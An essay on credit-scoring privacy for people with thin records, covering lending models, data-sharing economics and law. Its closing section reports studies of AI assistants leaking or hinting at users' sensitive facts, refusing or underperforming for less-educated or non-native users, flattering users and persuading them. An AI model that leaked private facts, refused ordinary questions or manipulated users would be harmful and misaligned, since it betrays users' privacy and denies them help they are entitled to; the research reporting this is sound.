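A lender could collect even less data by accepting proof of a single fact. The home carer in the cash-flow example receives about $2,400 a month. Instead of providing six months of statements, her bank could sign a message confirming that her income was above $2,000 in each of those months. Cryptographers have also devised ways for her phone to prove this from a signed bank statement without showing the statement, so the bank need not know she is applying for a loan. Either way, the lender sees nothing about her clinic, church or relatives.

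A single fact gives the lender less information than a bank statement. Someone who earns $1,950 fails the income test, even if she spends very little. The lender can ask more questions, but each answer reveals more about her income. Ten well-chosen questions of the form "is it above this amount?" can place any income between zero and $10,240 to within $10, so the protection depends on limiting the number of questions. An applicant who declines to prove the fact may also look like one who cannot, much as Chilean lenders read risk into missing records.

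The most ambitious approach is encrypted computation, in which a lender runs its model on data it cannot read. Staab and colleagues report that it offers strong guarantees but still requires too much computation and communication to be practical for many large systems. A lender running a logistic regression on 15 inputs has a much easier job. But the applicant is normally the one who can decrypt the score, so the lender needs some assurance that she reports it honestly.

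None of these methods changes the loan itself, so the carer could keep every bank record on her phone and still be offered $300 on ruinous terms. The methods also cannot hide everything in programmes like Togo's, where somebody had to learn which subscribers to pay.

### Lending to everyone

The most thorough way to collect less data is not to score people at all. The best test of this comes from a business in which almost everyone repays. Dushimimana, Wambui and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Create a Credit Score Model*, analysed 3,002,667 airtime loans made to 41,391 customers over 16 months. The lender, ComzAfrica, works in 16 countries. When a customer runs out of credit, the company pays the phone operator for more, then collects the money plus a fee of about 10% from the customer's next top-up. If the customer never tops up again, the company loses the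 full amount.

Customers failed to repay 30,809 of the loans within three months. The article gives this default rate as 0.01%, but its own counts put it at about 1%. At that rate the models were no help, because they predicted that nearly everyone would repay, and the best one identified fewer than 1% of the defaults.

Dushimimana and colleagues then tested the models on a balanced sample, one loan per customer, in which about half had defaulted. The best one approved 85% of the customers who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted. From those shares, anyone can work out when a score is worth having. If a share *p* of loans goes bad, the profit per dollar requested is

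lending to everyone: 0.10 · (1 − *p*) − *p*

lending by the score: 0.85 · 0.10 · (1 − *p*) − 0.20 · *p*

The fees the lender loses by refusing 15% of its good customers equal the losses the score prevents when *p* is about 1.8%, and exceed them when *p* is lower. Dushimimana and colleagues put this threshold at 2%. They also found that the lender breaks even at a default rate of 8% without the model and 32% with it, compared with 9% and 30% from the formulas above.

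More generally, lending to everyone earns more as long as

*p* / (1 − *p*) < ( *r* · *m* ) / ( *l* · *c* )

where *r* is the margin on a good loan, *l* is the loss on a bad one, *m* is the share of good customers whom the score wrongly refuses and *c* is the share of defaulters it catches. For the cash lender in the break-even example, with a margin of 15% and a loss of 60%, the same score would start to pay at a default rate of about 4.5%. A weak score that catches 40% of defaulters by refusing 20% of good customers would start to pay only at about 11%.

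These thresholds assume that the score refuses a fixed share of people. A lender that can move its cut-off would refuse only the few worst risks when defaults are rare, and would do at least as well as if it lent to everyone. But the improvement would be slight, so in practice a lender with very few defaults still has little to gain from reading anyone's phone. Most Kenyan cash lenders can't do without scoring, since their new borrowers default far more often.

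"Everyone" also needs a qualification, because the data cover only customers who had met some eligibility criteria before ComzAfrica lent to them. The model used fairly little information about each customer, mostly loan records and phone spending. The phone operators did not share age or gender. The number of top-ups a customer made was not selected for the model, which is slightly at odds with Shema's finding about top-ups.

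Aid programmes can also skip scoring and pay everyone who registers, but with a fixed budget each person then gets less. Togo had money for 29% of those who registered in its rural programme, so paying everyone would have cut the $10 payments to about $2.90.

### Small first loans

A lender that faces more defaults can start everyone on a small loan and offer larger ones to those who repay. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018) calls this progressive lending. It is a cheap way to screen borrowers because the early loans are small, and it gives them a reason to repay because they lose access to later loans if they default.

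The 1,000 applicants whom a lender refused outright in the break-even example, half with a 10% risk of default and half with a 40% risk, show how this works. Suppose the lender gives each of them $10, drops anyone who defaults, and raises the loan to $100 after two repayments:

| Round | Loan | Borrowers | Defaults | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 1,000 | 250 | −$375 |
| 2 | $10 | 750 | 165 | −$113 |
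| 3 | $100 | 585 | 113 | $338 |
| 4 | $100 | 473 | 80 | $1,114 |

By the third round the average risk has fallen below the lender's cut-off of 20%, and by the end of the fourth the lender is about $960 ahead. With six months of bank data, it would have earned $3,750 on the first round of $100 loans. So the data is valuable to the lender, but mostly because it saves time. The stepped loans reach all 1,000 people at first, including the 500 whom the bank data would have excluded, and the lender learns only whether each person repaid.

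The calculation assumes that people repay $100 as reliably as $10, but some will repay two small loans to get a large one and then keep the money. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* warns that such schemes may have perverse effects. *Effects of increasing credit limit in digital microlending* (Shema, 2022), a study of airtime lending in East Africa, found that raising people's limits reduced both their repayment and their later borrowing. A good record on small loans therefore doesn't prove that a customer can manage a bigger one, and Aggarwal's question about affordability applies to each increase.

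Stepped loans are also hard on people who default once. In the example, 172 of the 500 safer borrowers default at some point in the four rounds. Similarly, only 1% of ComzAfrica's loans went bad, but 19,783 of its customers, or 48%, count as defaulters. Chance alone would produce roughly that share, since someone who takes 72 loans with a 1% risk on each has about an even chance of defaulting at least once. A lender that bars people for a single default will in time bar many reliable borrowers, so it needs to give them a way to borrow again, such as the instalment plans that Burlando and colleagues tested.

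The record of defaults can itself harm borrowers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* reports that by 2020 credit bureaus had negative listings for 3.2 million Kenyans, mostly over mobile loans. If every applicant gets a first loan, more of them will be listed over sums that are trivial to a bank. A lender could avoid most of this harm by not reporting small first loans to the bureaus until the borrower has moved up one or two loan sizes.

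Lenders usually combine small first loans with a score. M-Shwari starts people on a small limit and raises it over time, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*, but it gives a first loan only to those whose score qualifies. A combination like this could still use much less data. Kenyan lenders already expect to predict repayment far better for existing customers than for new ones, so a lender could start with a light fraud check, such as confirming the applicant's identity, and then use repayment records to decide on further lending.

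### Kenya's Hustler Fund

Kenya's Hustler Fund comes close to lending to everyone with public money. It still scores borrowers, though more loosely than commercial lenders do, so it is not a true test of lending without scores. More than 68% of its loans are non-performing, meaning long overdue.

No commercial lender could survive that. If it recovered nothing from the unpaid loans, it would need a margin of *p* / (1 − *p*), or more than 200%, on the rest. A government can absorb the loss as a subsidy, but the subsidy then goes to borrowers who default, while those who repay get only a cheap loan. Cash grants with the same total cost would at least not reward people for defaulting.

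It is hard to say how much of the failure comes from the loose score, because the president promised not to report defaulters and some borrowers may have seen the loan as a gift from the government. The contrast with ComzAfrica suggests that how a lender collects repayment matters more than how it selects borrowers. Both lend small sums to people they know little about, but ComzAfrica takes repayment from the next top-up, so a customer who wants to use the same number again can hardly avoid paying.

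A cash lender can copy that by taking repayments straight from a customer's mobile-money account, as Airtel does in Malawi. It would need less information about people before lending, but would have more power over their money afterwards. The lender could take wages that a borrower needs for food before the borrower can spend them.

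## Whether people can freely agree, and whether the law holds the limits

A lender that reads a customer's texts, or takes repayments straight from her account, will usually point out that she agreed to it. People disagree about how much that agreement is worth.

Some people regard any ban on sharing personal data as paternalism. They argue that the cleaner in the earlier example, who could borrow $300 by giving a lender access to her phone, knows her own needs better than a regulator does, and that a ban would take away this option without giving her a better one. They add that people with extensive credit records can already show that they repay, and she wants the same chance. Critics reply that she isn't free to refuse if refusing means she gets no loan.

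Having only one good option doesn't make choosing it unfree. A patient who will die without an operation has no real alternative to agreeing, and nobody thinks the surgeon does wrong by operating. Critics of lenders who collect borrowers' data therefore need to find some other fault. One is that the lender may ask for more data than the loan requires, much as a surgeon would be wrong to demand the patient's diaries. Another is that borrowers may not understand what they accept. Fewer than a third of Kutchova's borrowers in Malawi knew the exact fee, and a fee is much easier to understand than what a company might do with the contents of a phone. Less obviously, one applicant's agreement can make refusing worse for the next applicant.

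### How voluntary sharing becomes compulsory

Economists call this last process unravelling. Suppose four equal-sized groups of applicants default at rates of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. Each applicant knows her own risk and can prove it at no cost by sharing her bank records. Lenders assume that anyone who shares nothing has the average risk, which is 20% at first. Because lenders compete, they charge each borrower only enough to break even, *l* · *p* / (1 − *p*). If lenders lose 60% of each bad loan (*l* = 0.6), an applicant who shares nothing (*p* = 0.2) pays $15 on a $100 loan.

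| Who has shared | Average risk of those who stay silent | Charge for a silent applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | $15.00 |
| The 5% and 15% groups | 30% | $25.71 |
| The 5%, 15% and 25% groups | 35% | $32.31 |

The two safest groups share their bank records first, because proving their risk cuts their charges to $3.16 and $10.59. Lenders then know that anyone who hasn't shared belongs to one of the riskier groups. The 25% group pays $25.71 if it doesn't share and $20 if it does, so it shares too. Only the 35% group is left, so lenders can identify its members as surely as if they had shared their records.

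Sharing was voluntary, and at each step the people who shared did better than if they had not. Yet the 25% group now pays $20, up from $15 before anyone could share, and the 35% group pays more than twice what it did before, though it shared no records. A lender that charged everyone $15 and refused applicants above its 20% cut-off would turn both groups away.

Half the applicants gain from this, and they had been subsidising the other half, so the outcome isn't obviously unfair. The argument against paternalism still holds for those who gain, but not for the 25% group, whose agreement shows only that sharing was better for them than not sharing once others had shared.

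### What can stop the chain

The chain depends on sharing being free. If people put a value on keeping their records private, some will stay silent even though it costs them money. With the same invented figures, and everyone valuing privacy equally, the outcome on a $100 loan would be:

| Value of privacy to each applicant | Groups that share |
|---|---|
| Under $5.71 | 5%, 15% and 25% |
| $5.71 to $9.41 | 5% and 15% |
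| $9.41 to $11.84 | 5% |
| Over $11.84 | None |

The best estimate of what borrowers would pay for privacy comes from Tang's *The Value of Privacy*, which used large field experiments on a Chinese online lending platform. The experiments varied both the loan terms and what applicants had to disclose. More people finished their applications when the platform asked for less information. Tang estimates that applicants valued keeping their social network ID and their employer's contact details private at 230 yuan, a little over $30.

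If people valued their privacy that highly, everyone in the example would withhold their data on a $200 loan, but only the riskiest group would do so on a $1,000 loan. Interest grows with the loan, while the value of privacy probably grows much less, so larger loans should put more pressure on people to share. The comparison is rough because Tang estimated the value of contact details, which a debt collector could misuse, rather than bank records. Where lenders refuse applicants who withhold their data, the applicant stands to lose the whole loan instead of a few dollars in charges.

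Applicants may also not know how risky they are, which is likely for people with thin records, who have had little chance to find out how a lender would rate them. An applicant who doesn't know which group she belongs to would face an average charge of $16.51 if she shared and $15 if she didn't, so she would stay silent. If most people are in her position, silence isn't a bad sign.

People have other reasons for silence too. Tesary Lin, who studies how consumers value privacy, notes that the "nothing to hide" argument holds only if people want privacy solely because their data would get them a worse deal. Some people dislike being watched, and others distrust the company that is asking. Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) show that US households trust financial technology firms much less than banks to keep their data safe, so a reliable borrower might refuse a loan app and share the same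 records with a bank. A lender that took every refusal as a warning would misjudge such people. But Lin also warns against assuming that people who value privacy more are like everyone else. Where motives are mixed, staying silent probably still hurts a borrower, but less than in the example.

Forbidding lenders to hold silence against anyone is expensive. Suppose the two safest groups share their data and get low prices, while the law fixes the charge for silent applicants at $15. The lender then loses an average of $7.50 on every $100 it lends to a silent applicant, and must either recover the loss from the people who share or stop lending in that market. A ban on using the data at all is more stable, because nobody can use it to prove anything and silence carries no information. The safest applicants bear most of the cost of a ban because they lose their discount, as reliable borrowers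 in Chile did when lenders could no longer see who had defaulted.

Google came close to testing such a ban in India in 2019, when it stopped Android apps from using certain phone data for lending. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of more than 200,000 applications to a large Indian lender between 2017 and 2022, which compared Android users with iPhone users, who were unaffected by the change. Applications from Android users rose by about 26%. If the new policy caused the rise, the lender's demand for data had been keeping willing borrowers away, and the ban gave them an option they had lacked, which would weaken the charge of paternalism.

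The result warrants caution because the comparison assumes that iPhone owners, a small and probably richer minority in India, would otherwise have followed a similar path to the other group. The result also covers applications rather than loans, and a lender that sees less data may approve fewer people.

Someone who shares her data may still mind doing so. In *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that people who worry more about privacy also want digital services more, which offsets their concern. So a loan app's having many users is weak evidence that they are happy with its terms.

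### What the message was for

Besides consent, another possible test is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the doctor has broken a norm.

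When a Kenyan borrower receives 2,000 shillings from her sister through M-Pesa, Safaricom texts her a receipt that concerns both women. If a loan app reads that text, the information also goes to a lender, as a condition of borrowing. The borrower can accept those terms for herself by tapping a button, but she can't accept them for her sister, who has never dealt with the lender and whose name it now holds. The case against reading a clinic's message on the same phone is clearer, because no ordinary norm of lending entitles a lender to read medical messages.

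Nissenbaum holds that a new flow of information that breaks a norm is suspect, but can be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Borrowers have long had to show their income, so there is a fair case for passing the payment totals to the lender, but almost none for passing on the clinic's message. The Rwandans whom the Center for Financial Inclusion interviewed made a similar distinction, accepting checks on mobile-money transactions more readily than checks on airtime top-ups.

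The theory has trouble with practices that people get used to. Kenyan lenders have been reading borrowers' texts for years, and if nobody objects for long enough, reading them may become the norm. Nissenbaum's appeal to the purposes of a setting helps, but somebody still has to decide what the purposes of lending are. A defender of choice can also object that the theory lets other people's expectations overrule a borrower who doesn't mind. I think that objection has force for the borrower's own payments, but much less for her sister's.

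### The United States: limits on paper

American law comes closest to leaving the choice with the customer. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule on open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other firms. The rule would require banks to hand over a customer's data when she asks, and the firms receiving it to accept limits on its use.

CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* sets out those limits. A firm may collect, use and keep only data that is "reasonably necessary" to provide the product the customer asked for. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of the data don't qualify. Permission to collect lapses after a year unless the customer renews it, and she must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it, without cost or penalty. The home carer's lender could therefore use her transactions to decide on her loan, but could not sell the record of her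 weekly donations to a church.

The rule deals fairly well with function creep, but it has two gaps. First, firms may use data to improve the product the customer requested, and a lender could probably argue that this covers training its scoring model on her records. Second, the ban on penalties protects only customers who withdraw permission, and nothing in the section stops a lender from refusing an applicant who never gives it, so every step in the example could still happen.

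Nobody can enforce the CFPB's open banking rule at present. Its text is still in the federal code, but the law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026), describes it as a rule that "exists on paper, but not in practice". Banking groups sued on the day the rule came out. In October 2025 Danny Reeves, a federal judge in Kentucky, barred the CFPB from enforcing it while the agency wrote a new one (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Judge Delays Effective Dates of CFPB's Open Banking Rule*, 2025). One of his grounds, as National Law Review explains, was that the CFPB lacked clear authority to forbid banks from charging for access.

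The CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review in early August 2026 without making its contents public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The proposal was still under review in October, and the usual 90-day review period ended in early November, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data-sharing systems to banks. Publication would open a public comment period, so a binding new rule is some way off.

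Most of the argument has been about whether banks may charge for the data. Fees matter to people with thin records because a flat fee per request would take up a far larger share of a $300 loan than of a $30,000 one. But the CFPB also reopened the questions of privacy and security, so the limits on how the data can be used are in doubt. The Consumer Federation of America and the American Economic Liberties Project asked the agency to keep those limits (Consumer Federation of America's *CFA and AELP Urge CFPB to Maintain Core Protections in Section 1033* (2025)).

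New York may act first. Two bills introduced there in March 2026 would ban access fees and, unlike the federal rule, cover small firms' accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee when Bloom Credit described them. Lenders still collect bank data through private contracts and customers' passwords, without the restrictions that the court's order suspended.

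### The European Union: some data is off the table

European law relies less on the applicant's agreement. The European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. Each member state implements it through its own legislation, so the details will vary.

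Before lending, a creditor must check, in the borrower's interest, that the borrower can repay. It may use information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as far as necessary and proportionate to the size and risk of the loan. It may not use data that EU data protection law treats as sensitive, such as health, religion and ethnic origin, or data from social networks. EU rules on credit databases also ban the use of any such data in those databases. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the directive, according to the text published by the Council of the EU.

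This is paternalism of the kind the first side objects to, since an applicant can't trade her medical history for a cheaper loan even if she wants to. The unravelling argument is a defence of it, because when nobody may offer the data, nobody looks suspicious for withholding it.

The proportionality test could restrict lenders as much as the outright bans do. A lender would struggle to justify reading everything on a phone for a €200 loan, and a call log isn't obviously information about someone's finances. Bank statements are plainly relevant, but they also show payments to clinics and churches. The directive has no guidance on how a lender should read the statements without seeing those payments. One answer would be to calculate the credit score on the borrower's phone.

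Two provisions directly affect people with thin records, in opposite ways. A lender may not base its assessment on credit history alone, which should help someone like Nguyen, who had money but an empty file. The lender must also refuse anyone whose assessment does not show that they are likely to repay. An applicant with no credit file and no proof of income therefore has a right to a broader assessment but will probably fail it. Aggarwal, who wanted lenders to have stronger duties to check affordability, would presumably accept that result.

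When software makes the assessment, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, put her own case and have a person review the decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of a woman whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data. That right comes from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and does not depend on the new directive. Arroyo Amayuelas (2024), in *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, expects some overlap between the two laws.

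The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Until then, European borrowers have to rely on the directive and the GDPR.

### Kenya: a strict law and an open inbox

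Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the European model closely. Companies must collect data for a stated purpose and take no more than that purpose needs. Under the Act, whether someone agreed freely depends partly on whether the company made its service conditional on data that the service doesn't require. The Act's list of sensitive data is broader than Europe's and includes details of a person's property and family.

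The SMS scraping that Mwesigwa and colleagues observed in Nairobi in 2025 is hard to reconcile with this. A lender can argue that it needs the payment messages, but it can't easily justify reading the rest. Android's permission to read texts covers the whole inbox, so the customer can't agree to share only the payment messages. The sister who sent 2,000 shillings also has rights under the Act, and nobody has asked for her consent.

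Kenya's data protection commissioner has fined lenders, but mostly after someone complained. People complain about what they notice, such as a debt collector calling their employer. A borrower has no reason to notice an app reading a message from a clinic. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore tend to catch misuse of data but miss needless collection.

Lenders also have few better options than reading borrowers' texts, because Safaricom doesn't want to share its payment records. If phone companies had to send a customer's payment statement to a lender at her request, with limits on use like those in the suspended American rule, lenders would lose their main excuse for reading her texts. This would not free her from having to share the statement, and once most borrowers did, those who refused would be at a disadvantage.

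## What AI assistants learn about their users and how well they guard it

A loan app in Nairobi reads a customer's texts to decide whether to lend to her. An AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT that answers questions and carries out tasks, may read the same kind of records to help her plan a budget. This use is easier to defend because the assistant is helping her rather than making a decision about her. But an assistant can end up holding more information about her than any lender does, and it also writes to other people on her behalf.

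### How an assistant builds up a picture of someone

Much of what AI assistants learn about their users comes from what people type. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which looks at how disabled people think about assistants that remember, cites research showing that people disclose more to an agent when they believe it is a computer that won't judge them. Someone who would hide rent arrears from a bank clerk may describe them in full to a chatbot.

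Memory carries those disclosures into later conversations. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly stored what users asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a background process that summarizes the user from many past conversations without being asked. The company's example is a diver who asks what to buy for "my photography setup" and gets advice that fits the camera they mentioned months earlier.

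Users can also connect outside records. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, Americans on free and paid plans can link their bank accounts through the data aggregator Plaid, and their credit report and score through the bureau Experian. *Health in ChatGPT* covers medical records from US hospital systems and Apple Health data from phones and watches. Google says its assistant, Gemini, can draw on a user's email, calendar, documents, photos, saved searches and maps, and YouTube history.

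The assistant can then infer things nobody told it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models, the software behind these assistants, can guess personal traits from small cues in ordinary writing. A user who asks for fully cooked food, pasteurised cheese and an aisle seat has probably revealed a pregnancy.

Some of the information is about other people. OpenAI suggests that users tell ChatGPT about a debt to their parents or how they split the rent with a partner, so that it can save this as a "financial memory". The parents have no say in this, just as a borrower's sister has no say when a Kenyan loan app reads her M-Pesa payment.

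### What the companies keep, train on and advertise with

OpenAI protects connected health records more firmly than bank records. It promises not to use connected health data, or conversations that draw on it, to train its main models or target ads, whatever the user's settings. It may use conversations about connected finances for training if the user's general training setting allows it, and its finance page contains no similar promise about ads.

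That difference matters because ChatGPT now carries advertising. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says tests began in the United States in February 2026, on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. With personalisation on, past chats and memories can help select the ads. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. It doesn't name money trouble as one of them, and some financial firms may advertise if they meet the company's criteria. It therefore seems possible for a loan ad to appear beneath a conversation about overdue rent.

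Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. But they can choose the contexts in which their ads appear, so a lender could guess something about anyone who clicks through. Users can turn personalisation off, though ads will still reflect the current conversation. Those on the Free plan can remove ads by accepting fewer messages and features, and people who can't afford a better subscription have no other way to avoid them.

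Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, went further in December 2025 when it began using conversations with its assistant to personalise ads and posts across its apps in most regions. It excludes religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and union membership from ad targeting, but again not debt. Thirty-six organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice, according to EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025).

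Anthropic has taken the opposite position on ads and committed to keeping its assistant, Claude, free of them (*Claude is a space to think*). It trains on consumers' chats if they allow it or if its systems flag a conversation for safety review. As of December 2025, it excluded raw material from connected services such as Google Drive from training unless someone copied it into the chat (Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*). Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but if a user permits training, it may keep a de-identified version for up to five years. Google trains on "limited info" but not directly on a user's inbox or photo library, according to its *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*.

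Companies can change these rules, and OpenAI has already changed its defaults for health data. In January 2026 it said it would keep the new health information separate from other chats, as Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported. By July it had found that more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside the separate space, so it let the assistant use connected records in any conversation, asking permission first by default (OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Since September, new connections have started on a setting called "Allow low-risk actions", which appears to stop the assistant from routinely asking permission. The July change had a sensible reason, and users can restore the stricter setting. But few people change defaults, and US medical privacy law doesn't cover the data, because it binds only health providers, insurers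 and the like.

Removing information is also laborious. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat may leave a separate memory made from it, and that turning memory off doesn't delete old chats. To remove one fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat, any files that contain the fact and any mention of it in the memory summary, then disconnect any app where it appears. The summary doesn't list everything, so she may not know what to look for.

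### Weaker help for people with little on record

AI assistants learn from recorded text, and languages differ enormously in how much of it exists. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 language models on the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with a lot of recorded text and those with little. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps. Because the questions were translated, the test doesn't measure whether models know less about some countries' rules than others'. A Kenyan who asks in Kikuyu whether a small lender may call her employer needs a model that has learned Kenyan rules as well as Kikuyu, and people have written less about those rules than about American ones.

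Connected accounts also leave some people out. ChatGPT's finance feature covers only the United States and only institutions that Plaid can reach, and some of those banks share balances but not full transaction histories. The home carer from the cash-flow example could connect her account and ask which bills are due before payday. A market trader in Nairobi who keeps her money in M-Pesa would have to type in her figures, as would an American without a bank account. A credit-invisible person, such as Nguyen on first arriving, would have no credit report to connect. Memory also offers the most to people who already use the assistant for much of their lives.

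If a mother and son share a phone and use one account, its memory will mix his exam revision with her blood pressure. IFC had a similar worry about credit scores based on data from shared phones. OpenAI advises using a separate account or project for another person's health information, but users have to know these options exist. A shared account also exposes each person's information to the other, because anyone holding the phone can ask ChatGPT what it remembers.

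But knowing more about a user can make an assistant's answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put different invented biographies before the same factual questions. Models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and least accurately when it described someone with both. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

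This is close to what Nopper called a visibility penalty. The models date from 2024 and real users don't introduce themselves with a biography, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Still, a memory summary is in effect a biography that the assistant reads before it answers. Memory can also distort answers in less troubling ways. According to Huang and colleagues, *PersistBench* (2026) shows that models with memory often bring up irrelevant facts and tend to tell users what they want to hear.

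### Whether assistants keep information in its setting

Researchers test assistants' discretion with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most now rely on Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented users with more than 100 personal facts each and gave models tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each task, some facts are necessary and others inappropriate. A loan application, for example, should include the user's income but not their medical history.

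The worst of the leading models had a violation rate of 69%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was only 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over forty tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts repeatedly. An assistant that rarely reveals information on any one task can still reveal a good deal over a year of use.

CIMemories counts facts that a model reveals outright. Huang and colleagues tested whether a recipient could work out a sensitive fact that the model never mentioned. They built 10 fictional users, each with 27 harmless memories, then added three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The assistant then handled a routine request, such as booking a hotel for a conference. They scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records.

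A second model then played the recipient. It saw only the request and the reply, and made three guesses about the user. Some guesses would be right by luck, so the researchers repeated everything without the sensitive records and subtracted:

leakage = average of ( *G*₁ − *G*₀ )

*G*₁ is 1 if the recipient named the secret after any of five replies written with the records in memory, and 0 otherwise. *G*₀ is defined the same way for replies written without the records. If the recipient guessed diabetes in 30 of 100 cases with the records and in 5 without them, the leakage would be 25%.

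In the table, the first figure in each cell is for an ordinary prompt, and the second is for a prompt telling the model to protect private information:

| Model | Stated the secret | Let the recipient infer it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3%, 0.0% | 40.8%, 25.2% | 95.1%, 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1%, 0.9% | 26.1%, 16.2% | 90.9%, 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7%, 0.0% | 19.4%, 16.3% | 92.0%, 91.2% |
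| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0%, 2.9% | 55.7%, 27.4% | 97.5%, 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2%, 14.7% | 61.3%, 37.4% | 97.1%, 94.8% |

A one-sentence instruction nearly stopped three of the models from stating secrets outright, but it did much less to stop them from hinting. For example, a model booking for a diabetic user asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator, a colleague, infers that the user has diabetes. An assistant whose user was behind on rent might similarly hint at it by asking a friend organising a trip for the cheapest room and more time to pay.

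A case counts as a leak if any of five replies gave the secret away, but a real user sends only one. Ignoring the small correction for luck, GPT-6.1-Sol's 25.2% means that a single reply leaks between about 6% and 25% of the time, depending on whether the leaks cluster in the same cases. The recipient was also a capable model asked to guess the secret, while a busy hotel clerk may not try. But a company that runs every incoming message through such a model would be just as attentive.

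The measured loss in usefulness, at most 2.3 points, is probably an underestimate. Huang and colleagues count a task as complete if the reply meets every need the user stated outright. A model therefore loses no marks when it stops asking for the low-sugar breakfast, though a diabetic traveller might want it. They respond that the assistant can ask discreetly, for example whether the room has a fridge, without mentioning medicine. This works for the fridge, but it is harder to ask a friend for more time to pay without saying something about money.

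Other tests find a sharper trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that models with fewer privacy violations often did their tasks less well. *CI-Work*, which simulates office assistants that search internal documents, found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and the more useful assistants often committed more of them. The trade-off probably depends on how much private material a task needs. Booking a hotel needs little, while an office assistant that has to search files for relevant facts will bring up irrelevant ones too.

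Training can make models better or worse at protecting personal information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) shows that further training on harmless-looking examples, for instance to make a model more helpful, can weaken its ability to judge which information suits which context, so that it mentions a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used only about 700 invented examples to train models, rewarding them for including what a task needed and leaving out what it didn't. The models disclosed less and did their tasks about as well, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark with human judgements. This is encouraging, though the study tested facts a model states, not hints of the kind Huang and colleagues measured.

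All these tests also depend on someone's view of what is appropriate. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes a survey in which Tran and colleagues showed 300 ChatGPT users a range of data flows. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected the users' judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. The benchmarks mostly measure who receives a fact, so they may miss part of what users care about.

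### Does knowing someone make an assistant more persuasive?

An assistant could leak the information it holds about a user, or use it to influence them. The two best-known experiments on such influence seem to disagree.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with those facts had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than participants who debated a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have those facts, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

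Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. To personalize the chats, the researchers gave the model the participant's starting view and reasons, trained it on earlier conversations labelled with such details and nine facts about each person, or used a second model trained on the same details to pick the most persuasive reply. Personal data increased the shift in agreement by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

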